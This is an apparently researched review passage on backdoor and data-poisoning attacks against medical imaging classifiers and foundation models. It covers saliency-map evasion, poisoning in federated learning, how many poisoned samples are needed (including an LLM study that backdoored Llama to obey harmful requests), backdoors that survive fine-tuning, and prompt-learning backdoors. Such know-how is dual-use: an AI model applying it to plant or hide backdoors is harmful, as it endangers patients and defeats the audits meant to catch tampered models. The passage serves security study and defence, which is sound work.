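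This is weak evidence because it comes from a single X-ray, shown beside its clean version with the trigger circled in red. A radiologist would see only the triggered version and not know where to look. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study triggers placed where a radiologist would expect to find disease.

Saliency maps also do little to improve a test before the classifier goes into use. Each map explains the prediction for one image, and the testers have only clean images. A feature map that responds to the trigger stays close to zero on clean images, so it adds almost nothing to the saliency map. Saliency methods such as Grad-CAM are more likely to help later, if someone checks the map for a patient's image that contains the trigger.

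Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this difficulty with other saliency methods. They trained networks on hand and knee X-rays in which one class had a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Adding the tag, stripes or blur to an image from another class changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, much as a trigger would. The saliency maps highlighted the tag in images that had it, but maps of untagged images did not reliably show that anything was wrong with the network. The methods were poor at revealing the blur even when the researchers knew about it. They also tended to highlight the tag in networks that did not rely on it, so a highlighted mark did not necessarily affect the diagnosis.

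The same study asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who did not know about the planted signal gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4 out of 5 when they saw only its predictions, and 3 when they also saw an explanation. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better, but the study did not test them.

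### Attacks on the saliency maps

An attacker who controls the training can also manipulate the saliency maps. Fang and Choromanska (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, fine-tuned a chest X-ray classifier with an extra term in the loss. This term penalised any change from the original saliency map for clean images and rewarded maps that highlighted only the edge of the image for triggered ones. The trigger was a moiré pattern, the wavy lines that appear when someone photographs a screen.

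After the attack on Grad-CAM, the classifier's AUROC on clean images was still 0.837, and 99.9% of the maps for those images stayed correct. On triggered images, the highlighted area moved to the edge 83.7% of the time. This attack deliberately leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so it shows that a trigger can falsify the map, but not that the map can hide a false diagnosis.

In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) built a backdoor into a classifier of small everyday photographs. The trigger changed the prediction, but the explanation map still highlighted the object in the picture, as if the trigger were not there. With an ordinary backdoor, the same kinds of map clearly highlighted the trigger.

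Using a network with built-in explanations doesn't guarantee safety either. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked networks that explain a diagnosis by highlighting parts of the image that resemble learned examples. In a skin cancer classifier, they could hide the trigger from the explanation or make the explanation highlight something else.

A hospital could compare maps from several methods, since Noppel and colleagues found that an attack on one method usually did not fool another. But Fang and Choromanska fooled three methods at once by including all three in the training loss. These attackers all controlled the training. The attacker in the chest X-ray experiment could only add images and labels, and so could not add a term to the loss, but could still choose a trigger that is harder to see on a map.

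### Triggers with no single location

When a trigger is spread over the whole image, as in FIBA and WaNet, a saliency map has no single spot to highlight. Abbasi and colleagues warn that defences designed for compact, visible patches can fail badly against triggers that are blended, frequency-based or different for each image.

Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, tested both kinds of trigger on medical images. They trained ResNet-50 networks to detect tumours in brain MRI slices and malignant lesions in skin photographs from the ISIC collection. The poisoned images made up about 10% of a class. Two triggers covered large parts of the MRI slices. One raised every black background pixel from 0 to 1, and the other shifted pixels by a smooth random pattern called Perlin noise. The trigger on the skin photographs was pen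 marks.

The comparison covered three saliency methods. The plain method uses the size of each pixel's gradient to show how strongly that pixel affects the score. Input × Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a more detailed map from guided backpropagation.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Result of the saliency methods |
|---|---|---|
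| Background raised from 0 to 1 | 100% | Plain method highlighted the background; the other two missed it |
| Perlin noise | 96% | Rankings of the important pixels were unstable |
| Pen marks | 96% | All three methods located the marks |

Input × Gradient probably missed the altered background because it multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. If a background pixel has a value of 1 and a brain pixel has a value of 100, the same gradient gives the brain pixel 100 times the importance. Guided Grad-CAM has a different weakness, which comes from its use of guided backpropagation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared guided backpropagation maps of a bone X-ray from a trained network and from one with random parameters, and found them almost identical. A map can therefore trace the anatomy while revealing little about what the network learned.

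Nikulins and colleagues also deleted pixels from 25 triggered images, starting with those the maps ranked as most important. With the altered background, the network's confidence in its false tumour diagnosis stayed high until late in the process, because the remaining background was enough to activate the backdoor. With Perlin noise, the trigger overlapped the brain tissue that the network also used for ordinary diagnoses, which made it hard to separate the trigger's influence from the tissue's.

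In one case, a map may have revealed a backdoor without a triggered image. On a clean slice with a real tumour, the plain method highlighted part of the black background, and the researchers took this as a sign that the network was checking for the trigger. If this worked reliably, testers could look for backdoors with only clean images. But a map from an unpoisoned network might have looked similar, since Ma and colleagues found medical images can have large gradients in areas unrelated to the disease.

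Like the ink-dot trigger discussed earlier, the pen marks were real marks on skin rather than digital additions, but nobody drew them for the attack. The researchers collected 335 photographs that already contained pen marks, 294 of which showed benign lesions, and labelled all 335 malignant. A dermatologist who saw a heat map highlight a pen mark would have good reason to distrust the diagnosis, whether the cause was a backdoor or a shortcut.

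## Access to training data and the number of poisoned images needed

A firm that trains a classifier for a hospital can poison any number of training images, but a radiographer can alter only the images that pass through the department. Whether a radiographer could plant a backdoor therefore depends on how many poisoned images the attack requires.

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) focus on insiders whose ordinary jobs include adding to the data, such as radiology technicians, pathology staff, record keepers, data analysts and research coordinators. Such an attacker knows roughly what kind of network the developer uses, but cannot access the code, the training computers or the finished system. Possible motives include harming a particular group of patients, sabotaging a rival institution and financial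 gain.

An annotator who cannot edit pixels could still exploit a mark that some images already have, as Nikulins and colleagues did with pen marks.

Outsiders can add poisoned images too if developers gather theirs from the open web. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) points out that nobody reviews such collections before training. Large medical collections mostly come from hospitals, so outsiders have fewer chances to poison them, but a contributing hospital's own staff still could.

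A hospital that builds its classifier in-house still faces this problem. Its staff can reach the training data just as easily, and Abtahi and colleagues expect it to have fewer security specialists than a large vendor. They add that privacy law can slow an investigation, because finding a suspicious pattern may require analysing many patients' records together, though they consider this a practical hurdle rather than an insurmountable legal barrier.

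### One malicious hospital in a federated project

Hospitals that cannot share patients' images can still train a classifier together through federated learning. A central server sends every hospital the same parameters θ. Each hospital trains the model on its own images for a while and returns only the change in the parameters, Δₖ for hospital k. The server averages the changes from all K hospitals, adds the average to the shared model,

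θ ← θ + (1/K) Σₖ Δₖ,

and starts the next round. (Some systems give more weight to hospitals with more images.) The images stay where they are, so neither the server nor the other hospitals can search them for triggers.

According to *CARVY-FL* (2026), an attacker can either register fake participants or take over a genuine one. Fake participants are less plausible among hospitals that know each other. Abtahi and colleagues assume one compromised institution among 20 to 50. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests for backdoors in federated learning, assumes that the server is honest and that the attacker fully controls training at the compromised participant, including the images, the loss and the step size.

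Averaging models from many hospitals can weaken a backdoor, as the toy pneumonia classifier shows. Its weight on the white stamp is v, and it classifies a stamped pneumonia X-ray as healthy once v exceeds 3. Suppose one of 50 hospitals trains its copy until v is 6. The other 49 have no stamped images, so their v stays at 0. The average is 6/50 = 0.12, and the stamp has almost no effect.

However, the honest hospitals have no reason to lower v in the next round either, because the stamp never appears in their images. The malicious hospital's contributions therefore accumulate, even though averaging dilutes each one. If it raises v in its own copy back to 6 every round, the shared weight after r rounds is 6(1 − 0.98ʳ), which passes 3 in round 35.

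A faster method, called model replacement, scales up the malicious change to cancel the effect of averaging. In the toy example, a change 50 times as large would bring v to 6 in one round. However, a server that compared the sizes of the changes could easily notice it.

In a deep network, the parameters that respond to the trigger also help with ordinary diagnoses, so further training after the attacker stops may gradually weaken the backdoor. *BackFed* tests for this by training for 300 more rounds.

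*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports an experiment on four datasets of digits and everyday images. One of the 200 participants was malicious and took part in every tenth round for the first 200 rounds. When the participants had similar data, the trigger became highly effective on all four datasets, and accuracy on clean images stayed close to normal. In a further test, raising the share of malicious participants from 5% to 25% made the backdoor stronger.

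In federated learning, the number of poisoned images is a poor measure of an attack, because a malicious hospital can train on the same few images as often as it likes. How often the hospital takes part in training and how much weight the server gives its updates matter more.

Evidence from medical imaging is scarce. Abtahi and colleagues list a success rate of at least 60% for 250 poisoned samples at one institution in a federated medical project, but that entry concerns language models, and the study they cite for it is about poisoning such models during instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning.

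### The estimate of 100 to 500 samples

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical AI system, usually with a success rate of at least 60%, and that success depends on the number of poisoned samples and not on their share of the dataset. If so, an insider who could poison a dataset of 10,000 images could poison one of a million with the same number of poisoned images.

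Their figures for the main types of system are:

| System | Poisoned samples | Success rate | Size of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional image classifier | 100–500 | 70–95% | 10,000 to 1 million images |
| Vision transformer | 200–400 | 65–85% | 100,000 to 1 million images |
| Language model for clinical notes and diagnosis | 250–500 | 60–80% | 1 million to 100 million tokens |

These figures come from laboratory tests, mostly on non-medical data. The review prioritized studies that reported reproducible attacks with measured results, so it probably under-represents attacks that failed.

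The references for the two image rows are weak. For convolutional networks, the review cites *BadNets* for the claim that backdooring a network takes about 200 to 400 poisoned images, whether the training set has 10,000 images or a million. The *BadNets* experiments used handwritten digits and traffic signs and made no such comparison. For vision transformers, the review cites a 2018 paper, which predates that type of network by two years. A supplement lists ten more references for the table but doesn't assign them to rows.

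The review also describes eight hypothetical attack scenarios. In one, an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a million-image training set, and a pneumonia classifier begins to miss the disease in one demographic group. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for three. A high rating would require direct support from studies relevant to health care. Their estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months is expert judgement, and nobody has measured how long a hospital takes to discover a backdoor.

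### The study behind the fixed number

The main source for the claim about a fixed number is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They normally used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, so larger models got more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each consisted of the start of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

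The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

In that comparison the models grew along with the datasets, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution of the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and found similar results. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the amount of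 clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This is better evidence for the claim, because the model stayed the same.

The number of poisoned samples needed to plant a backdoor rose when many of them fell into the same training batch. The researchers suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of separate training steps. They tested only a few simple behaviours, and did not find out whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that make a model safe to release.

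The toy classifier suggests why the number of poisoned images might matter more than the poisoning rate. Suppose that 20 X-rays carry the stamp and that training uses batches of 16 X-rays. One pass takes 63 steps if the dataset has 1,000 X-rays and 6,250 if it has 100,000. In both cases, a pass includes 20 stamped X-rays, each of which pushes v upward by about the same amount, while the clean X-rays don't change v. So v rises about as much per pass with the larger dataset, even though the poisoning rate is 0.02% instead of 2%.

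This changes if the developer makes fewer passes over a larger dataset, because the classifier is trained on each poisoned image fewer times. Many training programs also shrink all the weights slightly at every step. Each pass over the larger dataset takes 100 times as many steps, so this shrinkage undoes more of the increase in v.

### Evidence from image models

Some medical experiments have succeeded with few poisoned images. An attack on PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays, succeeded 98.9% of the time with 1% of the training images poisoned, or about 47 of 4,708. Nikulins and colleagues reached 96% with at most 335 photographs of pen marks. Feng and colleagues used far more, about 1,700 images in each training run on skin lesions. These experiments do not show whether the same numbers of poisoned images would work in a much larger dataset.

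Most other image studies have the same limitation. Abad and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2% by replacing clean images with poisoned ones, so doubling the rate also doubled the number of poisoned images. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three common triggers failed completely at a rate of 0.1%, although attacks at 1% worked. The rate may have been too low, or there may have been too few poisoned samples.

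Carlini and Terzis varied the number of poisoned images and their share of the dataset separately. They trained models to match images with captions, using a dataset of 3 million pairs, and poisoned some pairs by adding a small patch to the image and giving it a caption for the target class. With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the data, about half of the attacks succeeded when the model was used as a classifier. They then kept the 300 poisoned images while reducing the dataset in steps to 50,000 pairs. This raised their share to 0.6%, but the strength of the backdoor hardly changed.

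With 75 poisoned images, the backdoor was equally strong in datasets of up to a million pairs but weaker at 2 million and 3 million, so the number needed depended somewhat on the dataset's size. To save computing time, Carlini and Terzis measured strength in this experiment by the similarity between the model's internal descriptions of two triggered images, not by how many images it misclassified.

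The paper also found that larger models were easier to attack. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it in every run.

*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which attacks the same kind of model through poisoned captions, kept the poisoning rate fixed and enlarged the dataset, so the number of poisoned samples grew. Attack success rose quickly and then levelled off. This fits the idea that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned samples, and that adding more beyond that makes little difference.

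A medical classifier usually learns from a fixed list of diagnoses instead of captions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested four poisoning attacks, two of which plant backdoors, on ordinary image classifiers. They kept the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the size of the dataset. Attack success showed no consistent trend as the dataset grew, though it should have risen if only the number of poisoned images mattered.

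Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that the poisoning rate is a poor basis for comparing attacks. Abtahi and colleagues cite them to support using the number of poisoned images instead, but the missing trend is a problem for that measure too.

The same study shows that a backdoor attack's success also depends heavily on conditions other than the number of poisoned images. One of the attacks had succeeded 86% of the time with 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. In a standardised test with the same dataset and number of poisoned images, but different networks and a tighter limit on visible changes, it succeeded only 1% of the time. The other backdoor attack succeeded 2.67% of the time. Both are clean-label attacks, which are generally less effective than stamping and relabelling.

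Better-designed poisoned images can reduce the number needed. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) notes that comparable attacks on CIFAR-10 usually need several hundred poisoned images, but reports success with 25 to 50 made by an image generator. Attacks can therefore succeed with fewer than 100 poisoned images, though using 100 to 500 does not guarantee success.

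### When the size of the dataset matters

Two mathematical studies help explain when extra clean data weakens a backdoor. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) ask how strong a trigger must be when an attacker poisons a small share π of one class. The trigger's strength, α, is how far it moves an image from the original.

In a linear classifier, the poisoned images shift the weights toward the trigger by an amount proportional to πα, where π is the share of training images that are poisoned and α is the strength of the trigger. Adding the trigger to a new image changes the score by α times that shift, which is proportional to πα². To keep this effect constant, α must grow in proportion to 1/√π, so if the share falls to a hundredth of its original value, the trigger must be ten times stronger.

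A network that learns its own features can develop one that responds to the square of the trigger's strength, α. If π is the share of images poisoned, training gives this feature a weight proportional to πα². A triggered image activates the feature by an amount proportional to α², so the total effect is proportional to πα⁴. If the share of poisoned images falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the trigger therefore needs to be only about 3.2 times stronger to have the same effect. In a test on data modelled on handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with such a feature and 15% of the time without it.

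Seddik and Seddik suggest that this explains Souly and colleagues' results. The poisoning rate still matters in Seddik and Seddik's equations, but less than in a linear classifier. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned images to a dataset and the developer then makes the dataset a hundred times larger, the original trigger becomes too weak.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned example can be enough. For a linear classifier, the strength r of the poisoned example must satisfy

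r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)),

where n is the number of training examples, R is the largest size of a clean example, C sets how heavily training penalises errors, and τ limits how closely clean examples may resemble the trigger. If some resemblance is possible, the required strength grows roughly in proportion to n. An image file cannot hold such a pattern indefinitely, because pixels have a maximum brightness. If clean images have nothing in common with the trigger, τ is 0 and the required strength is 1/√C, whatever the size of the dataset.

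In their experiments, much weaker poisoned examples than the formula requires also worked. The researchers did not examine whether a defender would notice them.

The number of poisoned medical images an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on how often the trigger appears naturally. Suppose that one clean X-ray in 1,000 has a certain marker and that an attacker adds 250 pneumonia X-rays with the marker, all labelled healthy. A dataset of 10,000 clean X-rays has about 10 with the marker, far fewer than the 250 poisoned ones, but a dataset of a million has about 1,000. The more of these clean X-rays show pneumonia and are labelled correctly, the harder it is for the classifier to learn to label X-rays with the marker as healthy.

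The same difficulty arises when an attacker wants a classifier to miss pneumonia in one demographic group. If 10% of a million X-rays come from that group and 1% of those show pneumonia, the dataset already has 1,000 correctly labelled pneumonia cases from the group. After the attacker adds 250 pneumonia cases labelled "healthy", 80% of the group's pneumonia cases still have the right label. A classifier that matched those proportions would give such patients a pneumonia probability of 0.8 and still detect the disease. To make the classifier miss these cases, the attacker would need many more images or an additional, rarer trigger.

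A direct test would add the same 250 poisoned X-rays to training sets of 10,000, 100,000 and a million images, train the same classifier on each, and compare the attack success rates. No well-known study has done this with medical images.

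## How backdoors survive fine-tuning and pass between models

Hospitals usually fine-tune a downloaded model, and if that model has a backdoor, fine-tuning it on clean images may do little to remove the backdoor. A hospital can therefore end up with a backdoored classifier even if attackers never gain access to its own images.

The toy pneumonia classifier shows why. Its score is z = −3 + 6a − vs, and suppose an attacker has published a version in which v, the weight on the stamp, is 6. When the hospital continues the training, the gradient for v is

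∂L/∂v = (y − p)s,

where p is the predicted probability of pneumonia, and y is 1 if the label is "pneumonia" and 0 if not. Every clean image has s = 0, so the gradient is zero whether the classifier gets the image right or wrong. A million clean X-rays would leave v at 6. Even if the training program also shrinks the weights, 10,000 steps with a step size of 0.001 and a shrinkage setting of 0.0001 would lower v by only 0.1%.

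Fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor without changing v. In the downloaded model, an X-ray with pneumonia scores 3, and the stamp lowers this to −3. If fine-tuning makes the classifier more confident and raises the X-ray's score to 7, the stamp lowers the score only to 1. The pneumonia probability is then 0.73, so the classifier detects the disease despite the stamp.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) point out in *Fine-Pruning* that fine-tuning a deep network on clean images doesn't update neurons that output zero on all of those images, so a backdoor stored in such neurons survives. But some networks use the same neurons for the trigger and for ordinary images, and fine-tuning does change those. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three backdoored networks on clean data, attack success fell from 100% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 44% for speech and from 99% to 92% for traffic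 signs. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes an analysis in which fine-tuning hardly changed the size of the weights.

The backdoor survives fine-tuning because the hospital keeps the attacker's parameters. In distillation, a developer instead trains a second model (the student) to imitate the first one's outputs. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that ordinary trigger backdoors almost always worked in the original models but almost never in students distilled on clean images. The paper also describes another kind of backdoor that does reach the student, because it uses parts of the network that clean images also activate.

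### COVID-Net before and after fine-tuning

The most direct medical test is *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection* (Matsuo and Takemoto, 2021). It used COVID-Net, an open-source network that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* (Hirano, Koga and Takemoto, 2020) had already shown that universal perturbations could fool COVID-Net. Anyone can contribute to an open-source project or publish a modified copy of its model, so a hospital might not know who trained the version it downloads.

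Matsuo and Takemoto split a public collection of X-rays into two halves, one for the attacker and one for an innocent user. The attacker's half had 6,978 training images. They put a nearly white square of 5 × 5 pixels near the lower right corner of 698 of these and gave those 698 images false labels. The square covers about 0.01% of a 480 × 480 image. They then trained COVID-Net on all 6,978 images for 50 epochs. The innocent user fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs on the other half, which had 6,980 clean training images. Each half also had 150 test images, 50 per class.

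Three versions of the attack gave every poisoned image the same target label. A fourth version, which the paper calls non-targeted, relabelled normal X-rays as pneumonia, pneumonia as COVID-19 and COVID-19 as normal. In the table below, "success" is the share of all 150 triggered test images that the model assigned to the target class or, for the non-targeted attack, misdiagnosed.

| Target class | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Success, backdoored model | Clean accuracy after fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning |
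|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.7% | 99.3% | 91.3% | 80.7% |
| Pneumonia | 78.7% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 60.0% |
| COVID-19 | 87.3% | 100% | 90.7% | 73.3% |
| Non-targeted | 91.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 11.3% |

(The paper prints the last two figures of the bottom row the other way round. This must be a slip, because its text puts the success rate at about 10% and describes the fine-tuned models as accurate.)

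The original COVID-Net had an advertised accuracy of 94.3%. A user who tested the backdoored model whose target was pneumonia would have measured 78.7% and might have rejected it. Fine-tuning on clean images raised the same model's accuracy to 96.0%, so an accuracy test would no longer have revealed a problem, but part of the backdoor remained.

### Correcting for images already in the target class

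The success rates for the targeted attacks include images that already belonged to the target class. These make up a third of the test set, so the baseline is 33.3%. Let R be the reported rate, q the share of target-class images that stay in their class when they carry the trigger, and s the share of the other images that end up in the target class. Then

R = (q + 2s)/3, so s = (3R − q)/2.

If the fine-tuned models still assign all the target-class images to the target class, q is 1. The reported 80.7%, 60.0% and 73.3% then mean that the models assigned 71%, 40% and 60% of the 100 remaining images to the target class. If q were 0.9, each of these three percentages would be five points higher.

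The models might have misclassified some of those images as the target class even without the trigger. The three fine-tuned models misclassified 13, 6 and 14 clean images. Even if all of these mistakes went to the target class, the trigger would still have changed at least 58, 34 and 46 diagnoses out of 100. The backdoor therefore survived fine-tuning, though much less reliably than a headline range of 60% to 80% suggests.

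The non-targeted backdoor did not survive fine-tuning in any useful form. Its success rate is the share of triggered images that the model misdiagnoses, which includes ordinary mistakes. The fine-tuned model got 13.3% of clean images wrong and 11.3% of triggered ones, so the trigger did not raise the error rate.

### Why some of the backdoors faded

Matsuo and Takemoto also published confusion matrices, which count the predictions separately for each true diagnosis. After fine-tuning, normal and COVID-19 images were the hardest to push into another class. The corrected rates agree with this, since the attack targeting pneumonia has the lowest rate, 40%, and the 100 images it tries to change are all normal or COVID-19. Some COVID-19 images still changed when the target was normal. At least 21 of the 50 must have, even if all 50 pneumonia images changed too.

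Matsuo and Takemoto attribute this to how different normal lungs and lungs with COVID-19 look. Poisoning had shifted the boundary between these two classes, and training on clean images may have moved it back. This accounts for the difficulty of pushing normal images into the COVID-19 class or COVID-19 images into the normal class, but not for the pneumonia result. COVID-19 and other pneumonias look alike, and they use this similarity to explain why the backdoored models tended to classify clean COVID-19 images as pneumonia. COVID-19 images should therefore have been easy to push into the pneumonia class. Another possibility is that fine-tuning changed this model more than the others, since its clean accuracy rose by 17 points. Stronger evidence for the correct diagnosis could then outweigh the trigger even if the trigger's own effect had not changed, as in the toy classifier.

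For the non-targeted attack, they suggest that one trigger can hardly shift the boundaries of every class at once. Simple algebra supports this. Suppose the trigger adds a fixed amount to each class's score: n for normal, p for pneumonia and c for COVID-19. Suppose also that the correct class always leads by a margin M without the trigger. Turning normal into pneumonia requires p > n + M, turning pneumonia into COVID-19 requires c > p + M, and turning COVID-19 into normal requires n > c + M. Adding the three inequalities gives 0 > 3M, which is impossible. A trigger with a fixed effect can therefore carry out a targeted attack but not this non-targeted one. For the non-targeted attack, the network has to combine the trigger with the features it uses to classify the lungs, and clean fine-tuning adjusts those features.

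Both halves of the data came from the same collection, which probably helped the backdoor survive, because fine-tuning on the user's images required little change to the network. X-rays from a hospital with different scanners and patients might change it more.

### From everyday photographs to X-rays

The attacker in the COVID-Net experiment knew which diagnoses the user's model would make, but someone who tampers with a general-purpose model would not. In *BadNets*, a backdoor planted in a network for US traffic signs still worked after fine-tuning on Swedish ones, but the two tasks are very similar. Matsuo and Takemoto (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Transfer Learning from Natural Images*, tested two tasks that are much less alike. They planted backdoors in ten kinds of ImageNet network by adding a 5 × 5 white square to 10,000 of 100,000 photographs and labelling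 them "tench", a fish. They then replaced the last layer and fine-tuned all the others on 1,800 clean chest X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia.

A pneumonia classifier has no "tench" output, but the layers before the last one still react strongly to the square. The new last layer was not trained on that reaction, and whichever diagnosis it happens to output becomes the target class. In seven of the ten networks, between 87% and 100% of triggered X-rays got the same diagnosis, compared with 49% to 54% in networks fine-tuned from clean models. The test images were split evenly between the two classes, so at 87%, the diagnosis changed for about three quarters of the images in the other class. The seven networks misclassified 1.3% to 4.1% of clean X-rays, about the same as the networks fine-tuned from clean models.

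The attacker cannot choose the resulting diagnosis, however, and would have to try the trigger on the finished classifier to learn what it does. The success rate counts whichever diagnosis the trigger favoured. In two of the seven networks that was "normal", which would hide disease, and in the other five it was "pneumonia". Matsuo and Takemoto tried other labels in only one network, where planting the backdoor with a shark, a wolf, face powder or a burrito as the label instead of a tench made little difference to the success rate.

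In the other three networks, VGG-16, VGG-19 and MobileNet, the backdoor's success rate stayed close to that of a clean model. Matsuo and Takemoto think these networks are too small to have spare capacity for a backdoor to survive in. That is plausible for MobileNet but not for VGG-16, which has about 138 million parameters in its standard form. DenseNet-121, where the backdoor worked 96% of the time, has only about 8 million. Planting the backdoor had also raised the ImageNet error rates of the two VGG networks by about 20%, so those backdoors fit poorly even before fine-tuning.

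These attacks used plain white squares and were not specifically designed to last. According to *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), many newer attacks are designed specifically to survive fine-tuning.

### Backdoors in models trained on images and text

Hospitals increasingly start from medical foundation models, large networks pretrained on medical images and their written descriptions. Most follow the design of CLIP, in which an image encoder turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers representing its features, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training makes the two vectors point in similar directions when the image and text belong together. To classify a slide, the software compares its vector with those of sentences such as "a histopathology image of tumour" and "a histopathology image of muscle", and picks the closest match. This method needs no training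 images for the new task.

MedCLIP, a foundation model for chest X-rays, was built to make use of X-rays without reports and reports without X-rays. During training it matches any X-ray to any report with similar labels. If Iᵢ lists the labels of image i and Tⱼ those of report j, the strength of the match is

Iᵢ·Tⱼ / (‖Iᵢ‖ ‖Tⱼ‖),

which is 1 for identical labels and 0 if they share none. Suppose an attacker relabels a pneumonia X-ray as healthy and the current batch has ten reports of healthy lungs. Training then pulls the X-ray toward all ten reports, whereas ordinary CLIP training would pair it with one.

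Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, exploited this. Their attacker downloads MedCLIP, fine-tunes it on data that includes triggered and relabelled X-rays, and uploads the result to a public repository. Beforehand, the attacker can also train the image encoder to keep its original features for clean images and make those of triggered images as different from the originals as possible. On a COVID-19 dataset, a white square covering about 2% of the image then succeeded more than 99% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was about 80%. Success was much lower with a batch size of one, where each image is compared with only one report, which supports the explanation about matching.

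On a pneumonia dataset, a black square trigger in a dark corner succeeded only 47% to 63% of the time, even with the preparatory step. The test set had two classes of equal size, so if the success rate included images already in the target class, these figures would show little or no effect. A frequency trigger like the one in FIBA succeeded at least 99% of the time on the same dataset.

The number of images the attacker needs to poison is unclear because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The poisoned share is 0.05% in the abstract, 0.5% in the main text and 5% in the conclusion, while the list of settings has values from 5% to 20%. The white square that succeeded 99% of the time is listed at 20%. Jin and colleagues measured these success rates on the altered model as the attacker would release it, so the rates do not show how much of the backdoor would remain after a hospital fine-tuned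 the model.

### A backdoor in the prompt

In prompt learning, the developer trains only the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. The text encoder receives each word as a list of numbers. The developer replaces the words "a histopathology image of" with lists of numbers that don't correspond to actual words, and adjusts them by gradient descent on a few labelled images. These numbers are the prompt, and they fit in a small file that is easy to share.

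A frozen image encoder looks like an obstacle to a backdoor, because it cannot learn to recognise a trigger. The prompt only changes the text features that represent each diagnosis. A trigger can work only if it already moves an image's features far enough for the prompt to separate them from those of clean images. Hanif and colleagues solved this in BAPLe by adjusting the trigger as well as the prompt. If u is the prompt and δ is a faint noise pattern, BAPLe minimises

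Σ_C ℓ(f(x; u), y) + Σ_P ℓ(f(B(x); u), t)

over both u and δ, where B(x) adds δ to the image and pastes a small patch into a corner. As before, C is the set of clean images, P the set of poisoned ones and t the target class. At each step, the attacker computes one gradient for the prompt and one for the noise, moves both, and cuts the noise back wherever it exceeds 8/255. The second half of this resembles PGD, except that the same noise has to work on every image.

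The attack needs little data. Hanif and colleagues used colon tissue slides in nine classes, with 32 images per class, and poisoned 8 of the 288 images. On PLIP, a pathology model, the trigger succeeded 99.9% of the time with patch and noise together, 93.7% with noise alone, and 82.8% with the patch alone. Clean accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for a clean prompt. With only two images per class, the attack succeeded 0.8% of the time.

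BAPLe's advantage over older triggers depends on the model. When the attacker trained only the prompt, a plain BadNets patch succeeded 28% to 51% of the time on three X-ray datasets with MedCLIP, but 94% to 100% of the time with BioMedCLIP, a model pretrained on many kinds of medical image. BAPLe succeeded at least 96% of the time with both models. BioMedCLIP's image encoder evidently reacts strongly enough to a small patch without BAPLe's added noise.

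BAPLe sometimes lowers clean accuracy enough to be noticed. On MIMIC, a collection of hospital X-rays, it lowered MedCLIP's clean accuracy from 58.5% to 47.2%. A hospital that had trained a clean prompt for comparison would see the difference, but one that outsourced the training because it lacked the expertise might have nothing to compare with.

### Carrying a prompt to another model

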